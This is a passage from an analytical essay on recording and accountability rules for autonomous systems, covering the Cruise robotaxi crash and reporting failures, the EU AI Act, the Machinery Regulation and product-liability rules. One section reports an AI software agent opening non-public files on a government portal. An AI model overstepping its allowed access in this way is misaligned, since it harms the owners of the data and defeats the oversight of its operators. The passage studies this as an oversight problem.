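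California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also met Cruise on 3 October. DMV officials said the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting said Cruise had played the full version. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not settle which version the officials had seen. Nobody had kept a reliable record of what Cruise showed the DMV, although the taxi's cameras had recorded the crash from nine angles.

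### Who knew, and what it cost them

The taxi's data could explain the dragging but not why Cruise's reports left it out. To find out why, Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails and internal messages, and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Some questions remained open. For example, the company's database recorded who had opened the crash file, but not whether they had looked at the photographs showing how far the taxi had moved.

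Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead them. That conclusion deserves some caution, because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed none of the regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, also observed that the findings omitted GM's internal discussions and almost all of Cruise's dealings with GM.

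Federal prosecutors also charged Cruise with providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors can still take the case to court if Cruise breaks the terms of a three-year agreement. The settlement with NHTSA cost the company another $1.5 million and required regular reports on its operations.

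The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide and, as Newsday reports, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. In its public statement on the findings, Cruise said that nine people, including senior managers, had left in December because of its response to the crash. The chief executive had also left. NHTSA later closed its investigation, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

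Both federal payments, $2 million in total, were for inaccurate reporting, not for the dragging itself. The crash is also a poor example of Matthias's gap, because Exponent could trace the dragging to a misjudged impact, the car's rules for responding to side collisions and a faulty map. The company was responsible for all three. It was harder to establish what the people who wrote and approved the reports had known.

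### Files on an Australian government portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI software agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government in September. Even if records existed in June, nobody who could act on them understood what had happened for about two months, and records are only useful for supervision if someone reads them.

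The two delays need different remedies. During the first, the company did not know what its own agent had done, so it needed people or software to review the agent's activity sooner. During the second, the company knew but the government did not. A legal deadline could have shortened that delay, as NHTSA's one-day rule was meant to do for crashes. But that rule's deadline ran from the day a company received notice of a crash, so the deadline under a similar rule for software agents would not have started to run until August.

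### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers of these systems and organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The organisations that use the systems must also assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover.

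Six months would be long enough for the knife case, but the Act might not help the visitor. Not every household robot counts as high-risk. The Act's duties for users exclude people who use a system privately, so the householder would not have to keep the logs. If the logs exist only inside her robot, the manufacturer may not control them, and so may not have to keep them either.

The Act requires a system's instructions for use to explain how to collect, store and interpret its logs. The people who oversee the system must also be able to understand its output and stop it. The Act does not require a readable account of what the system did. People can demand a clear explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as a rejected job application, but not a list of everything a robot did in a day.

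The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, is closer to the ethical black box. Machines whose behaviour can evolve must record data on how their safety software makes decisions, and the data must remain available for one year. The rule covers only software with a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person comes near, so it might not cover a decision about where to put a knife. The data serve only to show national authorities, on request, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements, and the rule gives an injured visitor no right to see the data.

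The same regulation requires some autonomous mobile machines to send information to a remote supervisor, who must be able to stop them. The machines must also alert her to dangerous situations that need her attention. This helps her supervise them live, but she may still have no account of what they did while she was away.

For cars, the law focuses on who was in control. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. These entries show a court whether the person or the system was driving, which it needs to know before it can judge the driver or the manufacturer.

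When the Cruise taxi crashed, California's Vehicle Code required driverless cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The taxi began to drag the woman almost two seconds after hitting her, so a working recorder that met only this minimum could have missed the dragging. Cruise's car recorded more than the law required.

None of these recording rules requires regular accounts that a layperson can read. NHTSA's reporting order came closest, because it required a written description of each reportable crash. A householder could understand these descriptions, but the company wrote them, and only after a crash.

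A court may be able to order a clearer account under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If someone injured by a product presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the evidence to be easily understandable, if the cost and effort are proportionate. The visitor might then get a readable account of how the knife came to be in the fridge, but only by going to court.
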